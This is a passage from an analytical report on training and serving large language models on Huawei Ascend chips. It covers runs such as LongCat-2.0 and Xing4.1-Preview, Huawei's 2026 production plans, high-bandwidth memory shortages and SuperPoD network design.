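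A finished model is also easier for engineers to optimize. Its operations no longer change, so a few weeks of work on fused operators can benefit every later request. Training needs additional operations to calculate gradients, and researchers may change the design between runs. The slowest single operation in V4-Pro's training calculated gradients for sparse attention, and inference does not use that operation.

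Moving inference to Ascend is also less risky than moving training. An operator can send a small share of its requests to Ascend, compare the answers with those from Nvidia chips, and switch back if something goes wrong. Testing a full pre-training run would cost a laboratory more. In 2025, DeepSeek kept Ascend for inference after its attempts to train on the chips failed, which is consistent with this difference in risk.

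The order does not prove that Ascend chips are incapable of pre-training. An efficiency of 34% on V4-Pro suggests that they can do the arithmetic reasonably well once engineers have fixed the software. The order may instead reflect a shortage of Nvidia chips. A laboratory with few of them gains most by reserving them for training and serving its users on whatever else it can get, even if Ascend could do both jobs. Pre-training is the harder job, but LongCat-2.0 and Xing4.1 were both pre-trained on Chinese chips.

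## Language models pre-trained on Chinese chips

Chinese companies were pre-training language models on Ascend chips at least two years before Zhipu released GLM-Image, and some of those runs needed far more computing than GLM-Image did. Two more large runs followed in 2026, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 in June and China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview in November. Both companies published enough detail for outsiders to check at least some of their claims.

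### Models before GLM-Image

The speech-recognition and AI company iFlytek was among the earliest to pre-train a language model on Chinese chips. The US government put it on the Entity List in 2019, so it had good reason to look for an alternative to Nvidia. In October 2023, iFlytek and Huawei announced a cluster of about 10,000 Ascend chips. iFlytek then said it had used domestic computing power to train version 3.5 of its Spark language model, which it released in January 2024. It published little about the training run, so it is hard to judge how efficient the cluster was.

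China Telecom's line of Ascend models is better documented. *TeleChat to Xing4* traces it from the first TeleChat model through several generations, most of them open. The TeleChat2 models of 2024 ranged from 3 billion to 115 billion parameters, according to *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). China Telecom called the largest the first open model of its size trained entirely on domestic computing power. In 2025, TeleChat3-MoE became the first model in the series with more than a trillion parameters.

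Huawei published the most informative results. Its paper *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a 135-billion-parameter language model that Huawei pre-trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. The model's calculations ran at more than 50% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. *Pangu Ultra MoE*, published a month later, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reported performance comparable to DeepSeek-R1's. Training ran at 30% of peak speed. Mixture-of-experts models usually run at a lower share of peak speed because of the traffic between chips and because each expert works on a smaller batch.

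| Model | Announced | Parameters (active) | Chips | Share of peak speed used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 135 billion (all) | 8,192 Ascend | over 50% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | 718 billion (39 billion) | about 6,000 Ascend | 30% |
| GLM-Image | January 2026 | 16 billion (all) | probably Ascend 910B, number undisclosed | undisclosed |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | over 50,000, probably Ascend 910C | over 30% |
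| Xing4.1-Preview | November 2026 | 285 billion (17 billion) | 8,192 Ascend 910C | undisclosed |

Training Pangu Ultra took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual formula, roughly 200 times the estimated total for GLM-Image's generator if it was trained on one trillion tokens. GLM-Image therefore did not show that Ascend chips could handle larger training jobs than was already known.

### In what sense GLM-Image was a first

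Before GLM-Image, developers had already used Chinese chips to train large models that read pictures or generate video. MindVL, which reads pictures, was trained on Ascend chips. In June 2025, a team at Peking University released version 1.5 of Open-Sora Plan, an open video generator with about 8 billion parameters, and said it had trained the model fully on Ascend 910-series chips.

GLM-Image was probably the first open image generator with its main part trained on Chinese chips to lead its class in some respect, in this case rendering text. This claim excludes the decoder and the language model that Zhipu started from, because Zhipu did not say which chips they were trained on.

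Later claims to be first rely on similar qualifiers. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) calls its model the first "edge-native" text-to-image model (one small enough to run on users' own devices) trained entirely on China-developed accelerators. In the body of the report, the developers say only that it is among the first text-to-image models trained on such chips. They used 224 accelerators from Hygon, another Chinese chip designer, each with a peak of 196 trillion operations per second. Together, these had about the same peak speed as 58 Ascend 910Cs. The result matters mainly because it shows that a second Chinese supplier's chips could be used to train such a model. The developers had to patch individual operations and check that gradients were correct throughout the model before training was stable, and communication between the 56 servers then became a significant burden.

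### Whose chips trained LongCat-2.0

Meituan, best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* quotes the company as calling it the first trillion-parameter model to complete training and inference on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips. TeleChat3-MoE had already passed a trillion parameters, so the claim to be first depends on the number of chips. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that Meituan trained the model from scratch.

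Meituan has not said who designed the chips. Its *LongCat-2.0* model card on Hugging Face mentions only "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular kind of work, and a superpod is a group of servers joined by a very fast network. Several Chinese companies make chips that fit this description.

The best clues suggest that Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on Huawei chips. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's engineering notes by the maker of an AI browser, says that Meituan acknowledged HCCL in those notes. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* explains that HCCL is the part of Huawei's CANN software that handles communication between chips. A cluster of Cambricon chips, for example, would have had no use for it.

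The size of the superpods suggests that the chips were 910Cs. Tabbit reports that each superpod contained up to 48 machines. A server in Huawei's A3 series holds eight packaged 910Cs, so 48 servers would hold 384, the number of chips in Huawei's large 910C system. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, from xyzlabs, lists network links of 200 gigabits per second and 64 gigabytes of memory per die. The memory figure matches the 910C.

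An analyst cited in TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* instead attributed the training run to Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD. This is unlikely, because Huawei had scheduled that system for the last quarter of 2026 and Meituan released a preview of LongCat-2.0 in April. GMT8 Press, citing a Chinese news report based on unnamed sources, wrote that the preview was trained on 50,000 to 60,000 domestic cards. Meituan therefore very likely used the Ascend 910C, though neither company has confirmed it.

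The origin of the chips is less clear. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) describes LongCat-2.0 as the largest model to complete full training on "Chinese-made chips". But 50,000 packaged 910Cs contain 100,000 logic dies, about 3% of Huawei's estimated stock from TSMC, so Meituan could have done the whole run on dies made in Taiwan. The published evidence better supports calling the chips "Chinese-designed" than "Chinese-made".

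### How the LongCat-2.0 run went

Meituan pre-trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens. According to the model card, Meituan never had to roll back to an earlier saved copy of the model because training had gone wrong. DeepSeek had reported the same for DeepSeek-V3, which it trained on Nvidia chips. If Meituan's account is accurate, it is good evidence that a very large Ascend cluster can train a model stably.

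According to Tabbit, the company used operations that always give identical results from identical inputs, checks for bits flipped by hardware faults, and software that found a faulty link, moved traffic away from it and returned it to use only after a stress test. Identical results let engineers check a suspicious calculation by repeating it. Otherwise, a small difference between the two answers might come from a hardware fault or just from a change in the order of additions.

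Meituan says these measures reduced the daily failure rate by more than 70%. It did not publish the rate itself, so it is unclear how often the cluster still failed.

Utilisation also rose by half, to more than 30%, according to xyzlabs. That would match Pangu Ultra MoE's utilisation while using about eight times as many chips. But the figure is hard to reconcile with Tabbit's report that the run took more than a month. With 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion training tokens, LongCat-2.0 needed about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. 50,000 chips, each running at 30% of the 910C's peak of 758 trillion operations per second, would finish in about ten days.

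A few things could explain this. If Meituan counted dies instead of packaged chips, the calculation gives about 20 days. Meituan also trained on hundreds of billions of tokens from very long texts, and the formula leaves out the large amount of arithmetic that attention requires for them. The 30% figure may cover only good periods and exclude time lost to faults or spent tuning the system. If all the chips were available from the beginning, the average over the whole run was probably well below 30% of peak.

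By the same calculation, LongCat-2.0 took slightly less arithmetic to pre-train than Pangu Ultra, even though it has 12 times as many parameters, because only 3% of them are active on average. The main advance over Huawei's run of the previous year is that a company other than Huawei did the training, and managed far more chips and memory to do it.

Parts of the design probably made the job easier on these chips. Some of the model's experts return their input unchanged, so the number of parameters used ranges from 33 billion for an easy token to 56 billion for a hard one. Another 135 billion parameters are in a table indexed by short sequences of tokens, which takes memory but little arithmetic. Meituan also changed DeepSeek's sparse attention so that the chips read neighbouring pieces of memory together instead of fetching scattered ones, which helps most when memory bandwidth is limited.

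LongCat-2.0 was good but not the best model of June 2026. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests fixing problems in real software, Meituan reported scores of 59.5 for LongCat-2.0, 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Tabbit. LongCat-2.0 trailed GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several other tests, including web research, science questions and following instructions. Meituan acknowledged that the model was behind those two overall, according to TechRadar, and compared it with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was then four months old. xyzlabs reports that users placed it slightly above Zhipu's GLM-5.1 for coding and below GLM-5.2.

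Usage figures seem more favorable. Before the release, Meituan offered the model anonymously as "Owl Alpha" on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. It ranked third there by monthly tokens. xyzlabs finds this more convincing than a benchmark because, it says, developers were paying for those tokens. But Tabbit describes Owl Alpha as free, which would explain much of its popularity.

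### A model shaped for the 910C

China Telecom released the weights of Xing4.1-Preview in late November and formally launched the model on 4 December, according to IT之家's *中国电信发布星辰大模型 Xing4.1-Preview，基于国产芯片、框架完成训练* (2026). Unlike Meituan, China Telecom named its chips. 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) cites a matching statement from Huawei that the training run used 8,192 chips in its Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD systems.

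The most useful part of the company's technical report explains how to fit a model to the 910C, which has a strong matrix unit and a weaker vector unit. A large matrix multiplication uses every number it loads many times, so the matrix unit can keep computing even if memory is slow. Normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers, uses each number only a few times. It runs on the vector unit, and the matrix unit may have to wait for it.

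Every layer needs normalisation, routing and some scheduling, which is why China Telecom preferred 45 wide layers to 60 narrower ones. The table compares the two versions, with times relative to the deeper one:

| | 60 layers | 45 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Width of each expert | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 256 |
| Experts used per token | 6 | 8 |
| Time to first token | 1.00 | 0.83 |
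| Time per later token | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The two versions have almost the same number of expert parameters, because 60 × 1,536 and 45 × 2,048 both equal 92,160. The wider version does about a third more arithmetic in these experts for each token, but it trained about 10% faster because it has 15 fewer rounds of attention, normalisation and routing. The change speeds up training only if matrix arithmetic is fast compared with everything else, as it is on the 910C.

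China Telecom applied the same principle to attention. Its model, like GLM-5, uses DeepSeek's sparse attention. According to 量子位, the model's indexer selects tokens in only one of every four layers, and the next three reuse the selection. In a simulation with texts of 256,000 tokens, this design processed input 4.68 times as fast as one without sparse attention, but generated text only 27% faster. The developers warn that their simulation, which used Huawei's own software, may be optimistic.

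The model also drafts tokens ahead to generate text faster, as GLM-5 does. A small separate network proposes seven tokens at once, which turns seven small, sequential calculations into one larger matrix calculation. On HumanEval, a programming test, measured speed rose from 35.7 to 134.7 tokens per second. The gain was smaller on other tests, but speed rose by a factor of at least 2.67.

### Where the 15–30% gain came from

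The other part of the work was to stop chips from waiting for each other. A common way to train a model too large for one chip is pipeline parallelism, which gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers. At the start of a step, the last group has nothing to do until data has passed through the earlier ones, and at the end the first group runs out of work. With *p* groups and *m* batches of data, the idle share of the time is:

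(*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)

With four groups and eight batches, this is 3 ÷ 11, or about 27%.

China Telecom removed the pipeline. Each chip in a SuperPoD stores a slice of every layer, and the chips use their fast network to assemble each layer just before they need it. Each SuperPoD has its own full copy of the model, so only gradients have to cross the slower links between SuperPoDs. The chips exchange most of these gradients while they compute.

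China Telecom also reduced the computation needed for Muon, the optimiser, which works out how to change the parameters after each step. Muon has to process each parameter matrix as a whole, but the matrices are divided among chips. In the simple arrangement, every chip with a slice of a matrix assembles the full matrix, does the same calculation as the others and keeps only its own slice of the result. China Telecom instead assigned each matrix to one chip, which did the calculation and sent the others their slices.

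Training software can also either store intermediate results or recalculate them later. The team measured how much time and memory each operation took. One took 38 milliseconds to run and 193 megabytes to store, while another took 13 milliseconds and 516 megabytes. Storing the first result saves nearly eight times as much time per megabyte, so the software gives it priority. The largest saving came from calculating the indexer's gradients layer by layer, so the chips do not have to hold its intermediate results until the end of the step.

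| Change | Seconds per step before | Seconds per step after |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the pipeline | 36.4 | 31.8 |
| One chip per matrix in Muon | 31.8 | 28.9 |
| Choosing what to store | 28.9 | 26.9 |
| Earlier gradients for the indexer | 28.9 | 24.5 |

The developers measured the last two changes separately, so it is unclear how fast training would be with both. All the tests used 1,024 chips. The figures in the first row give a 14.5% increase in throughput, slightly less than the 16.1% in the report's summary.

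The team also reserved certain processor cores in each server for training and moved background tasks elsewhere. This raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192. A larger gain on more chips is to be expected, since all chips have to wait for the slowest. For example, if each chip had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a delay in any step, a delay would affect 5% of steps on 512 chips and 56% on 8,192.

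The widely repeated figure of a 15–30% gain from changes to the training system comes from 量子位, not the technical report. 量子位 adds that the gain was larger for long texts. The table is consistent with this, since going from 36.4 to 24.5 seconds means 49% more throughput on sequences of 262,144 tokens, which are far longer than most text in ordinary pre-training. The comparison is with China Telecom's own earlier system, so if that system was inefficient, a 30% gain could still leave Ascend well behind Nvidia.

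### What China Telecom disclosed about the run

China Telecom has not said how many tokens it used or what share of their peak speed the chips reached, but the test results allow a rough estimate of that share. The fastest step processed 16 sequences, or about 4.2 million tokens, in 24.5 seconds. By the usual formula, each of the 1,024 chips was doing about 17 trillion useful operations per second, or 2% of a 910C's peak. The formula underestimates the share here, because with such long texts attention probably takes more arithmetic than everything the formula counts. But even several times 2% would be low compared with the 34% that the Shenzhen team reached on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The main part of the run, presumably with shorter texts, may have been much more efficient.

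The number of chips is also slightly uncertain. The test cluster ran one process per "NPU", and Ascend software usually treats each of the 910C's two dies as a separate device. If China Telecom counted dies, its 8,192 cards were 4,096 packaged chips, and the estimated share of peak speed would double.

The Xing team gave a much more favourable figure during a livestream, saying its engineers had raised the 910C from 60% to 93% of the performance of Nvidia hardware with equal computing power. It is unclear which Nvidia chip the team meant or how it made the comparison. "Equal computing power" probably means equal theoretical peak speed. If so, the team was claiming that the 910C uses nearly as large a share of its capacity as the Nvidia hardware does, not that the chips are equally fast. 量子位, which reported the figure, co-hosted the livestream.

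Reports of the cluster's reliability differ. 云鹏 (2026) writes in *国芯训国模，真交卷了* that improvements raised the cluster's availability from 81.8% to 99.1%, cutting downtime from more than four hours a day to about 13 minutes. 量子位 reports availability of more than 96%, or up to an hour of downtime a day, and says that the time needed to recover from a fault fell from three hours to minutes. The two availability figures may cover different periods or define downtime differently. Part of the improvement came before training, when inspectors found more than 150 hidden faults in computing, network and storage equipment.

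Xing4.1-Preview did well on benchmarks among the Chinese models named in the coverage. In November, SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluation organisation, gave it 96.2 points for agent tasks, tied for third with Tencent's Hy3. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash led with 96.6, but a gap of 0.4 points means little when the best models are this close to full marks. The coding result is more informative because Xing4.1-Preview came third with 73.3 points, ten more than an older version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

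The named rivals are mostly from their makers' smaller and cheaper series. Zhipu, for instance, put GLM-5.4 into its coding service that same month. Neither article compares Xing4.1-Preview with the leading American models of November. On this evidence, Xing4.1-Preview is competitive with efficient Chinese models, but how it compares with the strongest models is unknown.

It is also less certain that post-training used Chinese chips. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times, cite media reports that China Telecom used Ascend chips from pre-training through to inference. The technical report uses the phrase "entirely on Ascend" only for a smaller, 29-billion-parameter model in the series. For the 285-billion-parameter model, it specifies the pre-training hardware but describes the post-training software without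 naming the chips. Pre-training is harder, so the uncertainty matters less than it would for a model like GLM-Image.

China Telecom is now training a trillion-parameter model on Ascend, and some faults that were harmless in the smaller model cause problems at this size. At one point the new model predicted text better than the smaller one but scored worse on tests. According to 量子位, the engineers traced this to small differences between the calculations done in training and those done when running the model. They had previously tolerated errors in the hundredths, but now had to reduce them to less than one part in ten million.

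### Whether the June statement still holds

Shen's statement of 17 June that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips was defensible at the time. Huawei had said that its Pangu Ultra MoE matched DeepSeek-R1, but that was a year earlier, and the field had since advanced. Only unnamed sources had identified the hardware behind LongCat-2.0's preview.

The statement stopped being true 13 days later, when Meituan published its account of LongCat-2.0. LongCat-2.0 may not have been the very best Chinese model, since users preferred GLM-5.2 for coding, but it was close to Zhipu's best and as large as DeepSeek's. Excluding it from the "top" models would leave only two or three. The evidence comes almost entirely from Meituan, which is a stronger reason for doubt, but most of what is known about training at any company comes from that company, including DeepSeek's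 account of its Nvidia chips.

As of early December, none of the companies that usually lead the Chinese rankings, such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, is known to have pre-trained a released flagship model on Chinese chips. That may change soon. 第一财经 reported in a headline on 19 November that Alibaba's Qwen team was already training its next model on chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip designer.

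ByteDance is a partial exception. Chi and Xu report that its research division, Seed, confirmed pre-training the Seed-OSS series of open language models on Chinese chips. They do not name the chips or say how many ByteDance used. ByteDance released the first model in the series, with 36 billion parameters, in August 2025. If the confirmation covers that model, ByteDance, one of China's largest AI companies, had pre-trained on Chinese chips five months before GLM-Image without publicising it. Seed-OSS is a side project compared with ByteDance's main models, though, and Chi and Xu describe it as a way to gain experience for larger training runs.

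## Huawei's plan to expand Ascend production in 2026

Meituan needed more than 50,000 chips to train LongCat-2.0, and few other Chinese laboratories can do the same unless Huawei makes far more chips. In late September 2025, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Huawei did not comment. Later estimates suggest that Huawei's total output in 2026 will exceed this plan, largely because of a new chip that does not need scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Huawei still cannot make enough chips for its customers.

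### What the target counted

Bloomberg's sources also gave a target in dies. According to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, which republished the report, Huawei wanted as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line in 2026, compared with up to 1 million in 2025. Each 910C has two dies. Huawei also planned 100,000 units of a newer chip with four, and together the two products account for the whole total:

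600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4 = 1.6 million

The four-die chip may be the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei had announced for late 2026. Epoch AI describes the 950 series as having two computing dies, flanked by what look like dies for input and output. If Bloomberg's sources counted all four, some of the 1.6 million dies do no AI arithmetic.

The totals for both years include dies that Huawei already had in stock, so a die that TSMC made in 2024 would count towards 2026 if Huawei packaged it that year. Bloomberg took the plan as a sign that Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC had relieved some of their bottlenecks, but the increase from 1 million to 1.6 million does not show how many more dies SMIC would have to make.

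Huawei could have entered 2026 with many of its more than 2.9 million TSMC dies unused. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips would have contained between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. Even if TSMC had made them all, Huawei would have had about 700,000 to 900,000 left for 2026, minus any lost in packaging. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about June 2026.

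SemiAnalysis's figures also cast doubt on Bloomberg's figure for 2025. Bloomberg's sources put output that year at about 300,000 910Cs, less than half of SemiAnalysis's estimate. Of these, 200,000 were for customers and the rest were for Huawei's own cloud business and possibly state-linked projects. If SemiAnalysis is right, 600,000 910Cs in 2026 would have been a small decrease from 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but it takes many of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, so this is only weak confirmation.

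### SMIC's capacity and yield

Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC will be able to process about 60,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre-class and more advanced lines in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025, an estimate they call conservative. How many Ascend dies that capacity could produce depends mainly on yield.

Large dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, a simple formula gives the yield:

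yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's 137-square-millimetre Kirin 9020 phone chip. Epoch AI assumes 70% of these chips work, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. The table's figures for Ascend dies are based on the same defect rate, Epoch AI's approximate die sizes and a standard estimate of how many dies fit on a 300-millimetre wafer.

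| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 |

Shrinking the die by 40% gives about three and a half times as many working dies per wafer. This is probably why Huawei made the 950's computing dies smaller than the 910C's, since SMIC would have to make most of them. The percentages are only illustrative, because SMIC has not published its defect rate, the 950 uses a newer process than the 910C, and a manufacturer can often switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the die as a slower version.

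SMIC could make a lot of chips even at these poor yields. Making 1.2 million 910C dies at 14 per wafer would take about 86,000 wafers, or 12% of SMIC's advanced capacity for the year. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that a yield of only 20% would still be enough for millions of Ascend chips. He and his colleagues forecast that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck by the end of 2025.

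TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, reported in April 2025 that SMIC's lack of extreme-ultraviolet lithography probably lowers yield and efficiency on its N+3 process and makes it hard to match American chips on cost. Low yields also affect which chips SMIC chooses to make. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC had given Ascend only a small share of its capacity because phone processors, which are smaller, made better business sense. Other designers, including Cambricon, want the same production lines.

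Huawei is trying to reduce its dependence on SMIC by building its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after it had bought almost none. They thought these factories could together exceed SMIC's output in 2026, but they also reported that SMIC was still making all of Huawei's high-volume chips in September 2025.

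Packaging can also ruin working dies. Bloomberg's sources said the 2025 shortage was partly due to the difficulty of joining two dies in a 910C. A failed package wastes both dies and the expensive memory beside them. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, describes the 910C as somewhat shoddily packaged and prone to overheating.

### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

A 910C with 128 gigabytes of memory needs eight HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Until the end of 2024 Huawei could get these from abroad. On 2 December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on HBM exports to China, with full compliance required by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone sent China 11.4 million stacks, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

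In September 2025, they expected this stock to run out by the end of the year. They forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Without smuggling, Huawei would then make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025. They thought SMIC could supply enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs if the memory were available. In trade talks with the United States, China asked for looser controls on HBM but not for access to TSMC or to lithography machines, which fits their view that memory was the main constraint.

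Epoch AI thinks the stock lasted longer. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, and that 20% of packages failed. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made roughly 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each from this memory. In millions of gigabytes, the calculation is:

stock: 13 × 16 × 0.8 = 166.4

used: (0.3 × 64 + 0.61 × 128) ÷ 0.8 = 121.6

left for 2026: 166.4 − 121.6 = 44.8

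That is enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks HBM smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save part of its stock. This addition is much less certain, because Epoch AI infers the amount of smuggling from unusually high sales at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the estimate highly speculative. Patel and colleagues believed the main smuggling route had closed by September 2025 but thought there could be others.

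The two forecasts are closer on Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI expects CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, to supply enough for about 240,000 of the new 950DT chips in a 96-gigabyte version, or 23 million gigabytes in total. SemiAnalysis forecasts 32 million. Even the lower figure may be optimistic, because Downing reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume as late as November 2026.

The biggest difference comes from the Ascend 950PR, which does not use HBM. Its memory is similar to the cheaper, slower kind that Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI expects the chip to make up half of Huawei's output in 2026.

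| Forecast | Date | Ascend chips in 2026 | Sources of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's sources | September 2025 | 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 newer chips | not stated |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | Chinese HBM only |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 430,000 910Cs, 750,000 950PRs and 320,000 950DTs | foreign stock, smuggling, Chinese HBM and slower memory |

Notebookcheck gives a higher estimate, with Huawei making about 1 million 910Cs in 2026 despite the shortages of dies and HBM. On Epoch AI's assumptions, that output would have required more than twice as much suitable memory as Huawei had.

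### How Huawei designed around the shortage

The 950PR and 950DT use the same computing dies but different memory. The 950PR is for processing prompts, which works with slower memory, while the 950DT is for generating answers and training, which need faster memory. Huawei can therefore reserve its HBM for the work that benefits from it most.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced both chips in September 2025. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) describes their memory as Huawei's own HBM, called HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM, because HiBL's bandwidth is low and, in a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the computing dies for the dense wiring that HBM needs. Epoch AI thinks HiBL is closer to LPDDR, a type of memory that is common in phones and that CXMT already makes in large quantities.

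The table compares these chips with Nvidia's. One petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, so speeds are directly comparable only when the numbers are the same length. Huawei's specifications come partly from *Huawei Connect 2025*, a summary of the roadmap by the market research company Forrester.

| Chip | Peak speed in petaflops | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
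|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 (16-bit) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960, as planned in 2025 | 2 (8-bit), 4 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 (16-bit), 1.98 (8-bit) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

The 910C's rated speed with 16-bit numbers is 77% of the H100's. Its actual speed is probably lower, since TrendForce cites a report of 60% and Notebookcheck puts it at about half. With 8-bit numbers, the 950DT has only half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. But its memory bandwidth is slightly higher than the H100's and half the B300's.

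Huawei does much worse against Nvidia's newest chips. The B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT with 4-bit numbers, and Epoch AI expected the gap to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027 as Nvidia moved to its Rubin generation. In 2025, the bank Bernstein similarly estimated that the 950 would have 6% of the performance of Nvidia's VR200, a Rubin product. Epoch AI expects Huawei's individual chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

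However, Huawei fixed several of the 910C's weaknesses in the 950. The new chip adds support for 4-bit floating-point numbers and for FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format that the 910C lacks. It also has more capacity for vector arithmetic, which China Telecom designed Xing4.1 to minimise. It can fetch memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, which helps with operations such as sparse attention that need small amounts of data from many places. The 950 also supports the programming model on which Nvidia's CUDA is built, so writing software for it should be easier.

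The 950DT's lower price makes up for part of the gap. Epoch AI assumed about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 would provide 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that Huawei had recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing a tight supply of components. If Epoch AI's assumption reflects the earlier price, the 950DT now costs $32,000, and the B300 provides over five times as much arithmetic and 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar.

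### Joining thousands of weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them into SuperPoDs. The 910C version, with up to 384 chips, has a peak of 300 petaflops. Any chip can send data to any other at 0.4 terabytes per second, even when they all transmit at once. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack has fewer but faster connections, at 0.9 terabytes per second per chip.

This kind of network becomes impractical with several thousand chips because it needs too many switches and cables. For the 950, Huawei designed a hierarchy instead. A rack has 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects eight groups into a system of 8,192. A chip can send 1 terabyte of data per second into the network, but messages to distant chips pass through shared links and may be delayed when those links are busy. Huawei has not published measurements of how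 much this slows a real workload.

Mixture-of-experts models suit such a system fairly well because the chips holding their experts exchange small messages. But the software still has to keep most of the traffic between nearby chips.

Xu said in 2025 that the 8,192-chip system would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, an upcoming Rubin system. The 144 refers to the number of dies, and Nvidia has since renamed the system NVL72, after its 72 packaged chips. Huawei's system would therefore use 114 times as many chips as Nvidia's. By this comparison, one Rubin chip has the computing power of about 17 Ascend 950s, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure.

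The 8,192-chip system was due in the last quarter of 2026, but Huawei seems to have built a smaller one. The version it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips and a peak of 1,000 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, according to *华为全联接大会* (董静, 2026), a report from the financial news site Wallstreetcn. In September, Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) gave 1,024 chips as the existing maximum. That is the size of one group in Huawei's hierarchy, so Huawei may have left out the upper layer of switches. At that size, the SuperPoD has about 16% less computing power than the single Nvidia system in Xu's comparison.

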